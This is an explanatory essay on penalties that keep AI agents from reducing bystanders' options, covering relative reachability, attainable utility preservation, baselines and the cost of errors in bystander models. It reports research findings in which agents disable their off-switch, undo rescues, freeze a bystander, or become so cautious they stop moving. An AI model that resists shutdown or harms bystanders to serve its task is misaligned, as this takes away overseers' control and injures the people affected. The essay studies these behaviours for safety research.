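# When an AI protects other people's options using a wrong model of those people

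## How a penalty for reducing other people's options works, and what it assumes

An option-preservation penalty is a term that designers add to an AI agent's objective to discourage it from reducing what bystanders could still do. Bystanders are people who share the agent's surroundings but whom it does not serve. An option is anything a bystander could still bring about from the present situation, whether or not they ever choose to. A delivery robot that parks across a fire exit removes an option even if there is never a fire. To calculate the penalty for this, the robot needs some model of who uses the building, what they can do and what they might want, and errors in that model carry over into the penalty.

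The idea of penalizing an AI for reducing other people's options comes from research on side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective doesn't include the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can hardly add one for every other object the robot might damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) attributes side effects to the agent's incomplete model of the world. In one example, a self-driving car drives fast through puddles and splashes pedestrians. Driving this way is optimal if the car's model includes travel time but not the effect on pedestrians.

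Amodei and colleagues already suspected that side effects themselves were the wrong target, writing, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They ultimately wanted an agent that understands the other agents around it, including humans, and does not harm their interests, but they said practical systems were a long way from having a rich enough model to do this.

### States, actions and values

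The formal work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the crate is, and which doors are open. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward is a number that measures how good a step is. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward expected from there on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

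Suppose reaching a tool store counts as 1, nothing else counts, and γ is 0.9. For someone five steps from the store, the value is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the only remaining route takes nine steps, the value falls to about 0.39. If no route remains, it falls to 0.

The value of a state depends on the policy of the person acting from it. A person who has never heard of the nine-step route gets 0 from a state even though the route exists there. The penalty therefore protects attainable value, which is how well a given bystander would do at a given goal from a given state, under the model's assumptions about that bystander.

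### The penalty and a crate

For each action *a* open to it, the agent computes

total(a) = c(a) + λ · Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, Vᵢⱼ(b) − Vᵢⱼ(sₐ))

and takes the action with the lowest total. Here c(a) is the agent's own cost of the action, in time or energy or lost task reward. Vᵢⱼ is the value that bystander *i* can attain at goal *j*, and sₐ is the state that the action leads to. The letter *b* stands for the baseline, the state against which the agent measures a loss. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps losses and drops gains, so a favour to one bystander cannot pay for damage to another. The factor λ is an exchange rate between the agent's own costs and other people's losses.

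The closest published formula is the "value-difference measure" of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in the DeepMind paper *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. For each source of value on any chosen list, it applies some function to the gap in value between the baseline and the current state, then adds up the results using a weight for each source. If each pairing of a bystander with a goal counts as one source and all the weights are 1, the result is the penalty above.

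Suppose a robot must put down a crate in one of three places. For the robot, the corridor is best, a spot in front of an old paint cupboard is worse by 1, and the yard is worse by 4. Ana uses the corridor to reach the tool store, and that access is worth 10 to her. If the crate blocked the corridor, she would get only 2, because she doesn't know there is a detour. A perfect planner in her place would take the detour and get 9.5. Nobody wants to use the paint cupboard, although it would be worth 10 to someone who did.

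| Where the crate goes | Robot's own cost | Ana's value afterwards | Loss to bystanders | Total with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| In front of the cupboard | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Yard | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

The robot rightly chooses the cupboard spot, but that choice depends on λ as well as on the facts about Ana. The corridor's total is 8λ, so if λ is below 0.125, the robot blocks her way even though its model of her is correct.

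Nobody has a formula that permanently settles λ, the weight on the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues say the weight should be high enough that a robot walks round a vase, but low enough that it still breaks eggs when someone has ordered an omelette. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the agent runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical procedures that move a threshold according to the errors seen so far. This provides a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

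A penalty also reduces useful work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents built on large language models could grant one another favours, some of which damaged the work of an absent team. With a penalty on harmful favours, the harm rate in the test's "trap" favours fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesting agents' success dropped by the same amount.

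### Penalties on the agent's own abilities

The early penalties of this family had no bystanders in them. Relative reachability, from the 2018 DeepMind paper, starts from how easily the agent itself could get to each state of its world. The reachability R(x; y) of state *y* from state *x* is γ raised to the number of steps that the best route takes (on average, if chance plays a part). The penalty is the average drop over all states *s* in the set S:

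(1/|S|) · Σₛ max(0, R(b; s) − R(current; s))

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in gridworlds, small boards of squares on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where it can still be moved. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could do so, was therefore at its maximum for both routes, and the agent took the short one. Relative reachability penalized the short route more, because the agent could no longer reach any state with the box elsewhere, and the agent took the longer route.

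Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of auxiliary reward functions. Their method, attainable utility preservation, charges the agent for any change in how well it could do on each function, compared with doing nothing. Up to a scaling factor the penalty is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the best value on auxiliary reward *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. They were thinking of designers who write a faulty reward and want to correct it later, so the agent had to remain able to do well on a correct reward that nobody had yet written down. Randomly generated auxiliary rewards did the job, and in their gridworlds as few as five were enough. Their explanation is that abilities rise and fall together: a crate stuck in a corner gets in the way of most things an agent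 could want to do.

Their penalty covers gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down would lose nearly all its abilities, so disabling the switch counts as a large gain. In their gridworld tests, the variant that penalised only decreases disabled the switch, while the full version left it alone. The loss-only formula for bystanders lacks this protection.

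*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) presents the third method, which assumes that someone may later want the agent to do another job in the same place. The agent earns an extra reward for its ability to complete possible later tasks, with every state of the world equally likely to be the next goal. If the method also includes the baseline and the environment has no randomness, the agent's incentives are the same as under relative reachability.

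### What counts as a loss depends on the baseline

In the crate case, nothing moves until the robot acts, so the baseline is obviously the clear corridor. But people also change the world, and much of what they do uses up options. The choice of baseline then determines which of those losses count against the agent.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Amodei and colleagues had warned that an agent penalised for distance from the starting state would resist every change, including changes made by other agents. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld to test this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and once the customer has eaten it, every state that contains the dish is out of reach. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt under both relative reachability and attainable utility penalties. The future-task agent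 of 2020 did the same when it had no baseline. Its designers then ran a default policy of doing nothing alongside the agent and disregarded any future task that would have been impossible under that policy. With this change, the agent stopped interfering.

That default, called the inaction baseline, is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. It can backfire in a different way. In another of the 2018 gridworlds, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

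At each step, Turner and colleagues compared acting with not acting from that point. Under this stepwise baseline, each effect counts once, and the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same baseline for a penalty that averages only negative changes. The baseline can miss delayed effects. A vase that the agent has just placed on a conveyor belt is still whole one step later, so the agent has to simulate both branches forward, with itself idle, to see the vase break. The 2020 paper gives a counterexample to this fix too. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind from the open door will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by shutting the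 door behind it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the default from the beginning of the episode.

Doing nothing may also be harmful. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause harm. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, and spilling coffee over the seats adds no penalty when measured against that baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this literature uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a claim about good performance.

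### From the agent's abilities to other people's

A penalty on the agent's own loss of abilities protects bystanders to the extent that they resemble the agent. It works for a vase, because a broken vase is broken for everyone. But suppose the robot with the crate has a floor plan and measures its own access to the tool store. Because it knows the detour, the penalty for blocking the corridor is only 0.5, and it puts the crate there. In effect, the robot models Ana as a copy of itself, as if she knew the detour too.

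Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, put other agents into the objective directly. Their acting agent learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), finishes its task, and leaves the environment to others. In the last step, as it reaches a terminal state s′, its reward is

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

The first term is the agent's ordinary reward r₁. The sum is the future return that others can expect from the state the agent leaves behind, calculated over a finite set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ serve the same purpose as λ. A value function in the set may represent one particular person, one of several guesses about the same person, or the combined value for a whole group, so the agent doesn't need to know how many others there are. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic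 Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, calls the distribution over these value functions a proxy for other agents' agency.

An agent with this reward gains by helping as well as by not harming. To get a pure penalty, Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with the lower of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The lower of the two equals V(s₀) − max(0, V(s₀) − V(s′)). The first term does not depend on what the agent does, and the second is the loss of attainable value. This variant is therefore the general penalty with a starting-state baseline and with probabilities as weights. (Other variants take the lowest value in the set in place of the average, or give each bystander a separate coefficient.)

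Their experiments in a simulated kitchen compare this reward with one modeled on the future-task method, in which the agent plans as if it will be the next cook itself. Both methods work when the two cooks have the same abilities. In another scenario, cooking leaves traces of peanut and the next cook is allergic. The agent that planned as if it would be the next cook wiped the kitchen down in one extra step, but the allergic cook still could not cook there. The agent that used the other cook's value function took two steps to disinfect the kitchen, and the allergic cook could then make the meal. In a third scenario, a tall agent may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needs an extra step to get it.

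A larger α₂, which makes the agent care more about others, did not always help. In a second gridworld, modelled on Minecraft, a small α₂ was enough for the agent to return a shared key, which helped the next agent greatly and took little effort. With a much larger α₂, the agent hauled materials for the next agent, and the average reward of the two went down.

These results show what happens when the model is correct, because the experimenters supplied a correct one. In almost all the tests, the acting agent knew the next agent's value function for certain, and in the rest it had a handful of possibilities. The other agents followed fixed policies and acted only after it had finished. *Be Considerate*, the 2021 preprint by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, includes a version for people who act at the same time as the agent, which needs guesses about their rewards instead of their value functions.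 The 2022 paper lists the main worry among its limitations, which is that an agent with an inaccurate distribution may fail to accommodate others or may harm them.

### What the model contains, and how it fails

A value function for Ana is one number per state, and a good many assumptions about her go into it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, write such assumptions out one by one. Their agent tries to increase people's power rather than pay for reducing it, but it needs the same information. A bystander model has four parts:

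- Who is present, and how many. Heitzig and Potham start from a given set of humans. In the crate case the set has one member, Ana.
- What each of them can do. This is the list of actions open to a person in each state. Ana can walk either route to the store.
- How they choose. In Heitzig and Potham's model a person sometimes follows a habit and otherwise is Boltzmann-rational, which means choosing better actions more often but not always, with a parameter β for how reliably. Ana takes the route she knows.
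- What they may want. Heitzig and Potham use a wide set of possible goals and deliberately give the agent no belief about which one a person actually has. Ana wants the tool store, and nobody wants the cupboard.

Errors in these parts produce three kinds of failure. A missed option is one that somebody relies on but the penalty does not count. If the robot's model leaves Ana out, the corridor has a total of 0 and the robot puts the crate there. Over-protection means doing extra work to keep an option that nobody wants or could use. If the model includes an imaginary painter, the cupboard spot has a total of 11, and the robot carries the crate out to the yard for no one's benefit. In a misjudged loss, the penalty covers the right person and goal but gets the amount wrong. If the robot assumes that Ana plans perfectly, it calculates her loss as 0.5 when it is actually 8, and leaves the crate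 in her way.

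## When a wrong model changes what the agent does, and how much it costs

The robot puts the crate wherever the total is lowest, so an error in its bystander model does damage only if it gives a worse place the lowest total. Many errors, even some large ones, don't do this.

### When an error changes the choice

Let L(a) be the loss that action *a* really causes to bystanders, and L̂(a) the loss according to the model. The error is e(a) = L̂(a) − L(a), which is positive where the model overstates the loss and negative where it understates it. The true total is T(a) = c(a) + λL(a), but the agent minimises T(a) + λe(a). If a* is the action with the lowest true total, the agent prefers another action *a* only if

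λ · (e(a*) − e(a)) > T(a) − T(a*)

The left-hand side is λ times the difference between the model's errors about the two actions, and the right-hand side is the true gap between them. An error that is the same for every action cancels out, however large it is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit faulty objectives, similarly defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true order of preference. If an agent simply takes the best-scoring action, the only part of that order that matters is which action ranks first.

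Each row of the table below changes one thing in the robot's model, with λ = 1. The excess is the true total of the place the robot chooses minus 1, the true total of the best place.

| Error in the model | Estimated total, corridor | Estimated total, cupboard spot | Estimated total, yard | Robot's choice | Excess true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | 4 | Cupboard spot | 0 |
| Ana undetected | 0 | 1 | 4 | Corridor | 7 |
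| Ana assumed to plan perfectly | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | Corridor | 7 |
| Cupboard taken as wanted | 8 | 11 | 4 | Yard | 3 |
| Ana counted twice | 16 | 1 | 4 | Cupboard spot | 0 |

Missing Ana and counting her twice both put the corridor's loss wrong by 8, but only missing her changes the robot's choice, because counting her twice widens a gap that already favoured the cupboard spot. Assuming that she plans perfectly makes the loss wrong by 7.5, which also changes the choice because it is just over the true gap of 7. If the model had put her value after the detour at 8.9 instead of 9.5, the corridor's total loss would have been 1.1 and the robot would have left it clear, even though the model still understated her loss by 6.9.

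The same arithmetic works when the model assigns a probability *w* to somebody wanting the cupboard. The cupboard spot's total is then 1 + 10*w*, which exceeds the yard's total of 4 when *w* is above 0.3. The robot then carries the crate to the yard, while at lower values the imaginary painter doesn't affect its choice. If the model is uncertain whether Ana exists, the robot keeps the corridor clear when the probability that she does is above 0.125, because 8 × 0.125 equals the cupboard spot's total of 1.

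Alamdari and colleagues calculated such switching points for a version of their Minecraft-like gridworld in which two agents work at the same time and share one key. If the acting agent's caring coefficient for the other agent is below 1/90, or about 0.011, it leaves with the key. Between 0.011 and 1 it returns the key on its way out, and above 1 it lets the other agent go first. The coefficient multiplies the other agent's reward, so misjudging that reward by a constant factor has the same effect as changing the coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.5, the acting agent would still return the key on its way out if it underestimated the other's rewards and penalties by a factor of 40, or overestimated them by any factor below 2.

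Some experimental evidence supports this tolerance, though it comes from penalties on the agent's own abilities. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, suggest that existing side-effect methods are "reasonably insensitive" to the assumed distribution of goals. In two gridworlds, they trained an agent with a penalty based on random goals, let it act for ten steps, and scored how well it could still do on a different goal. When that goal penalised the side effect, the agent beat one trained without the penalty by 472 and 495 points. When they reversed the goal, so that the side effect earned a reward, it trailed by only 2 and 20 points.

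The condition above applies to an agent that finds the best-scoring action. Smaller errors can still hamper an agent that learns by trial and error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a mathematical study of training on imperfect rewards, proves that learning can stall near a bad output that scores higher than the average output at the start of training, even if it doesn't score higher than the best output.

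### A ceiling on the damage

Let â be the action the agent chooses. Its estimated total is no higher than that of a*, so T(â) + λe(â) ≤ T(a*) + λe(a*). Rearranging gives

T(â) − T(a*) ≤ λ · (e(a*) − e(â)) ≤ 2λε

where ε is the size of the largest error in estimated loss for any action. The excess true cost is therefore at most 2λε. To reach that ceiling, the model has to overstate the loss from the best action by ε and understate the loss from the chosen one by ε. The table has no such case, since each faulty model is wrong about only one place. When Ana goes undetected, for example, ε is 8 and the ceiling is 16, against an actual excess of 7. To guarantee an excess of no more than 1 with λ = 1, a designer would need a model that is accurate to within 0.5 for every action the agent might take.

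Errors can add up over a long series of choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out a theorem that Singh and Yee published in 1994. Suppose an agent always takes the action that looks best according to an estimate of long-run value, and the estimate is wrong by at most ε in any state. The agent then falls short of the best policy by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Each step can lose up to 2γε, and the discounted losses add up to this limit. The limit is 18ε when γ = 0.9 and 198ε when γ = 0.99. Here ε is the error in the agent's whole objective, including the penalty.

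### Why missing a loss usually costs more than imagining one

The 2λε bound treats overstated and understated losses alike, but their worst cases are very different. Suppose the model only ever overstates losses, and that some action *h* is harmless even according to the model. The true total of the chosen action is no higher than its estimated total. Its estimated total is no higher than that of *h*, which is just c(h), the agent's own cost of doing *h*. So

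T(â) ≤ c(h)

and the excess can't be more than c(h) either, as long as costs aren't negative. In the crate case *h* is the yard, with a cost of 4. Subtracting the best place's true total of 1 gives a limit of 3, which is exactly what the imaginary painter costs. Adding a hundred more imaginary painters would not raise it, because the robot can always use the yard.

If the model only understates losses, the limit is λ times the part of the chosen action's loss that it misses. If the model leaves a person out, it misses their entire loss. The excess comes close to this limit whenever the safe alternative is only slightly worse for the agent than the harmful action. When the robot fails to detect Ana, the excess is 7 out of a loss of 8. If she needed the corridor to reach a defibrillator and her loss was 8,000, the excess would be 7,999, and the robot would still have saved only 1.

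The shared-key experiment of Alamdari and colleagues shows the same imbalance. With a coefficient below 0.011, the two agents' rewards added up to −147, because the second agent could not finish its task without the key. Above 0.011, the total was −58. It stayed the same when the coefficient rose above 1, because the acting agent lost 8 points by waiting and the other agent gained 8.

To guard against understated losses, a designer could give the robot a higher λ. With λ = 3, the robot that models Ana as a perfect planner gets a total of 1.5 for the corridor and leaves it clear. This doesn't help if the robot fails to detect Ana, because the penalty is still zero. It also makes the robot more sensitive to the painter, so that a weight of 0.1 on the painter, instead of 0.3, is enough to make it take the crate to the yard. Penalties computed over several candidate models also rely on the asymmetry,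 by counting losses that only some of the models include.

### Why stronger optimisation makes omissions worse

An agent with more actions to choose from has more ways around an overstated loss. If the robot could also reach a harmless spot at a cost of 1.5, the imaginary painter would add only 0.5 to the total instead of 3. But more actions make an understated loss more dangerous, because the agent picks the action with the lowest estimated total, and a harmful action can now have the lowest estimate. Suppose the building has a ramp that Ben needs to get inside, which is worth 10 to him, and the robot's model leaves Ben out. The omission has no effect as long as the robot can't get the crate to the ramp. If a stronger motor lets it do so at a cost of 0.5, the ramp has the lowest estimated total. The true total is 10.5, so the excess is 9.5.

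Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a strong version of this for objectives that leave out features. In their model the world has L attributes, and people want more of every one. Each attribute has a minimum, and shared resources limit how much of everything is possible at once. The designer gives the robot a fixed objective that covers only J of the L attributes, and the robot increases it as far as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective covers.

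This isn't always bad for people, and a second theorem gives two conditions under which it is. The first is that, for any level of human utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. Optimisation then eventually takes utility below any chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but not content diversity or community well-being. Total utility rises at first, then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

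For an option-preservation penalty, the omitted attributes would be the options of people the agent's model misses. Two of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions fit this case only loosely. They assume that lowering any omitted attribute frees resources for the robot's objective, but blocking Ben's ramp helps the robot only if the ramp is a convenient place for a crate. Their result is therefore most relevant where space, time or money is tight. Also, Ben's value can't fall below 0, so the harm to him can't exceed what his access was worth.

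One remedy they analyse is a robot that holds constant every attribute its objective omits, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. A penalty based on a bystander model doesn't solve this, since it protects only what the model includes.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study highly capable agents that pursue a fixed, faulty objective about outcomes. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe results from the agent's competence. They also prove that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better with a faulty objective than an agent that acts without any information. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the value of any other, which makes it unusually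 hard to avoid leaving something out of the objective. But a robot that learns Ana needs a clear corridor has probably learned something about ramps too. Marklund and colleagues also consider a version in which the agent generalises perfectly within known groups of outcomes, and argue that specifying a safe objective would still take an impractical amount of information.

Experiments only partly support the link between capability and harm. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in 5×5 gridworlds to help one user, with a reward that left out a simulated bystander. They measured the bystander's empowerment (how much its actions can determine the future state) in bits. A layout counted as harmful if the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant acting at random. They tested four levels of ability on 100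 random layouts each. At the lowest level the assistant could only push neighbouring boxes, and at the highest it could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps.

From the lowest ability level to the highest, the share of harmful layouts rose from 49% to 96% among assistants that inferred the user's goal, and fell from 43% to 27% among assistants that maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's inferred goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to freeze anyone because it calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, which already allowed for interference. In these gridworlds, extra ability made the omission more harmful only when harming the bystander helped with the task.

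### When over-protection does as much harm

The limit on the loss from over-protection depends on the robot having a harmless action. Suppose the yard is locked and the robot's model includes the imaginary painter. The corridor's estimated total is 8 and the cupboard spot's is 11, so the robot blocks Ana's way to protect the painter. The excess is 7, the same as if the robot had never detected her. The robot also chooses the corridor if the yard is open but using it would cause the robot itself a loss of more than 8. If every action causes some loss according to the model, the only guarantee is that the true total will not exceed the lowest estimated total, and exaggerated losses can raise that estimate without limit.

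Saisubramanian and colleagues note that their puddle-splashing car cannot avoid doing harm if every road to its destination has puddles. Their earlier method lets an agent give up at most a fixed amount of task performance to avoid side effects, which limits the agent's loss even when all its options are harmful. But the agent also won't give up more than that to prevent a serious harm, and they advise against the method where safety is critical.

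Protecting bystanders can also leave the person the agent serves worse off. Yang and colleagues tried an objective that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly.

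Overprotecting one bystander can also leave another worse off. In an example in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, an AI agent and Bob both want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's garden. Each step takes away 1 point, and Alice loses 20 if someone walks on her flowers. With a caring coefficient of 1 for Alice, the agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, which has the same effect as overstating her loss tenfold, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and Bob has to take the longer path. If everyone counts equally and the fence prevents one trampling, the net loss is at least 30 points, plus Bob's extra steps.

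## A list of possible goals that is too short, too long or wrongly drawn

The simplest way to model what bystanders want is to list possible goals and protect all of them, without trying to work out which ones anybody has. The crate robot's list might contain the tool store, the washroom and the bike shed. The robot learns nothing from what Ana does, so a mistake in the list stays there. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers could build the distribution over value functions by watching the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing, but they don't try any of these.

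### Missing goals and buried goals

If the tool store isn't on the list, and blocking the corridor doesn't affect any goal that is, the corridor's total is 0. The robot puts the crate there, at an excess true cost of 7, as it would have if it had never detected Ana.

Krakovna and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that rewarding an agent for being able to return to the starting state amounts to using a list with that state as its only goal. In small versions of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around, they compared this list with one containing every state. As in the box gridworld, the agent couldn't restore the starting state, here because it had to collect coins that then disappeared. On a board with two boxes, the agent pushed both into positions it couldn't undo when it had the one-goal list, but went around them when it had the full list.

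A long list can make a real goal count for too little. Relative reachability, for example, averages the losses over the list. Suppose the tool store is one of N goals and the crate doesn't affect the others wherever the robot puts it. The average loss from blocking the corridor is 8/N. Once the list has more than eight goals, this is below 1, the cost of the cupboard spot, so the robot blocks Ana's way.

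Adding up the losses avoids this problem, but goals that nobody has can then outweigh hers. Suppose the list includes ten imaginary goals that each lose 1 if the crate is in front of the cupboard, and ten more that each lose 0.5 if it is in the yard. The totals are 11 for the cupboard spot, 9 for the yard and 8 for the corridor, so the robot blocks the corridor again.

### Goals that are too coarse

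Ana wants to use a tool, and "reach the tool store" is only a stand-in for that. Suppose the robot could fit the crate inside the store, at a cost of 0.2, by throwing out the tools. Ana could still walk to the store in the same number of steps, so the robot estimates her loss as 0 and does it. The true total is 10.2, which is 9.2 more than for the best place. The coarse goal can also make the robot protect too much. If somebody else has already taken the tools, the robot accepts a cost of 1 to keep the way clear to an empty room.

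Empowerment, which measures how much control someone has but not over what, is coarser still. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising any drop in empowerment and found a counterexample. An agent that takes the sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place gains access to states with sushi and loses access to states with an intact vase. Its empowerment could stay the same, so it might not be penalised for breaking the vase.

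### Why random goals can work

By protecting a goal on its list, the robot can also protect one that isn't. Suppose the washroom and the tool store are at the end of the same corridor, but only the washroom is on the list. If blocking the corridor would make things worse by more than 1 for someone heading to the washroom, the robot leaves it clear, and Ana can still get to her tools.

Random goals can work for the same reason, since many different goals need the same open corridors and movable boxes, but they protect common needs much better than unusual ones. If a share *p* of all possible goals depends on something, a random sample of *n* goals misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten random goals, the chance of missing a corridor that 30% of goals need is about 3%, and the chance of missing a drawer that 1% of goals need is about 90%. A bigger sample would include the drawer more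 often, but if the penalty is an average, the expected penalty for destroying the drawer is still only 1% of the loss for a goal that needs it.

### One random goal in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried this with a single random goal in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying adjacent cells, and earns a reward for a task such as making grey cells in marked areas. The grid also contains patterns of green cells, which the reward ignores. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of an episode differ from how they would have been without the agent. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4.

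To create the random goal, the agent first moved around at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress what the agent had seen into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do on this reward, then 3.9 million steps learning its task, with an attainable utility penalty for changing how well it could do on the auxiliary reward. The table compares the results with those of an agent that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

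| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Make grey cells, with more green cells around | 63% | Lower |
| Make grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These agents were trained and scored on the same sets of eight boards. In a separate test with a new board every episode, some versions of the penalty still reduced side effects without reducing the reward.

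The 2019 gridworlds needed about five random rewards, but in SafeLife using four or eight worked worse than using one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. One possible reason is that the agent has to learn how well it can earn each auxiliary reward, and may learn this badly for some of them. In a related test, rewards built from more than one number were harder to learn and usually led to more side effects.

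When Turner and colleagues raised the penalty's final weight from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. A random reward made without the compression network reduced side effects only slightly on three tasks but by 48% on the task with yellow cells. The researchers also tried penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. On two tasks this penalty led to fewer side effects than the random goal did, but the agent earned less reward, and on the task with yellow cells it usually earned none.

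They again suggested that a single goal was enough because abilities rise and fall together, but they did not test this separately. They also suspected that the penalty helped the agent learn its task, which would explain the higher rewards.

In 2022, Turner and colleagues gave the approach a firmer theoretical basis by proving that an agent should stay able to complete a wide range of plausible objectives if it will learn its true objective only after a delay. A random list of goals is therefore useful to the extent that it represents the plausible ones. Random goals did well in the paper's experiments, which again used small gridworlds.

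The SafeLife goals concerned the agent's own abilities, and its model contained no other agent. This matters for bystanders because of a result in the 2020 paper. If an agent can certainly get from one state to another and back, in at most *k* steps each way, and rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, then the two states' values differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any goal, listed or not. With γ = 0.9, values range from 0 to 10, and a change that the agent can undo in one step alters them by at most 1. The SafeLife agent could therefore move crates at little penalty, because it could put them back. The crate robot can also pick its crate up again, but Ana may not be able to lift it.

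### Mistakes about the alternatives people had

Designers could base the list on what people do, but what a choice shows about a person's goals depends on which alternatives the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied robots that are wrong about those alternatives. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

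The same mistake could remove a goal from the crate robot's list. Suppose someone closes the corridor for a day and Ana, who doesn't know about the detour, goes home. If the robot assumes she knew about it, it may treat her decision as evidence that she doesn't want the tools.

Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four 20×20 gridworlds containing lava, with 24 trials for each kind of mistake. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from the set available to her. The robot, which assumed a different set, used her choice to infer how she felt about lava and time, then planned its own path. Regret is how much worse the robot did than it would have with the correct set.

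| Robot's set of alternatives, compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best path in either set? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Includes them all and adds more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Includes them all and adds more | No | 0.23 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 for every kind of mistake, so the errors often made no difference to how well the robot did. The negative numbers mean the robot did slightly better with the wrong set.

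The figures 0.04 and −0.04 differ only in sign because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns one mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and every pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Each harmful pair then has a counterpart that helps by the same amount. If a designer's mistakes tend to go in one direction, they may not cancel out.

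The worst mistake, with a mean regret of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7, can make the robot infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one case, the person had only two paths to choose from, both bad, and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every other path in the robot's set was shorter and had less lava than her choice, so the robot inferred that she preferred long paths with more lava. This can't happen if the robot's set includes everything she could have chosen, because it would then also contain the worse path she rejected.

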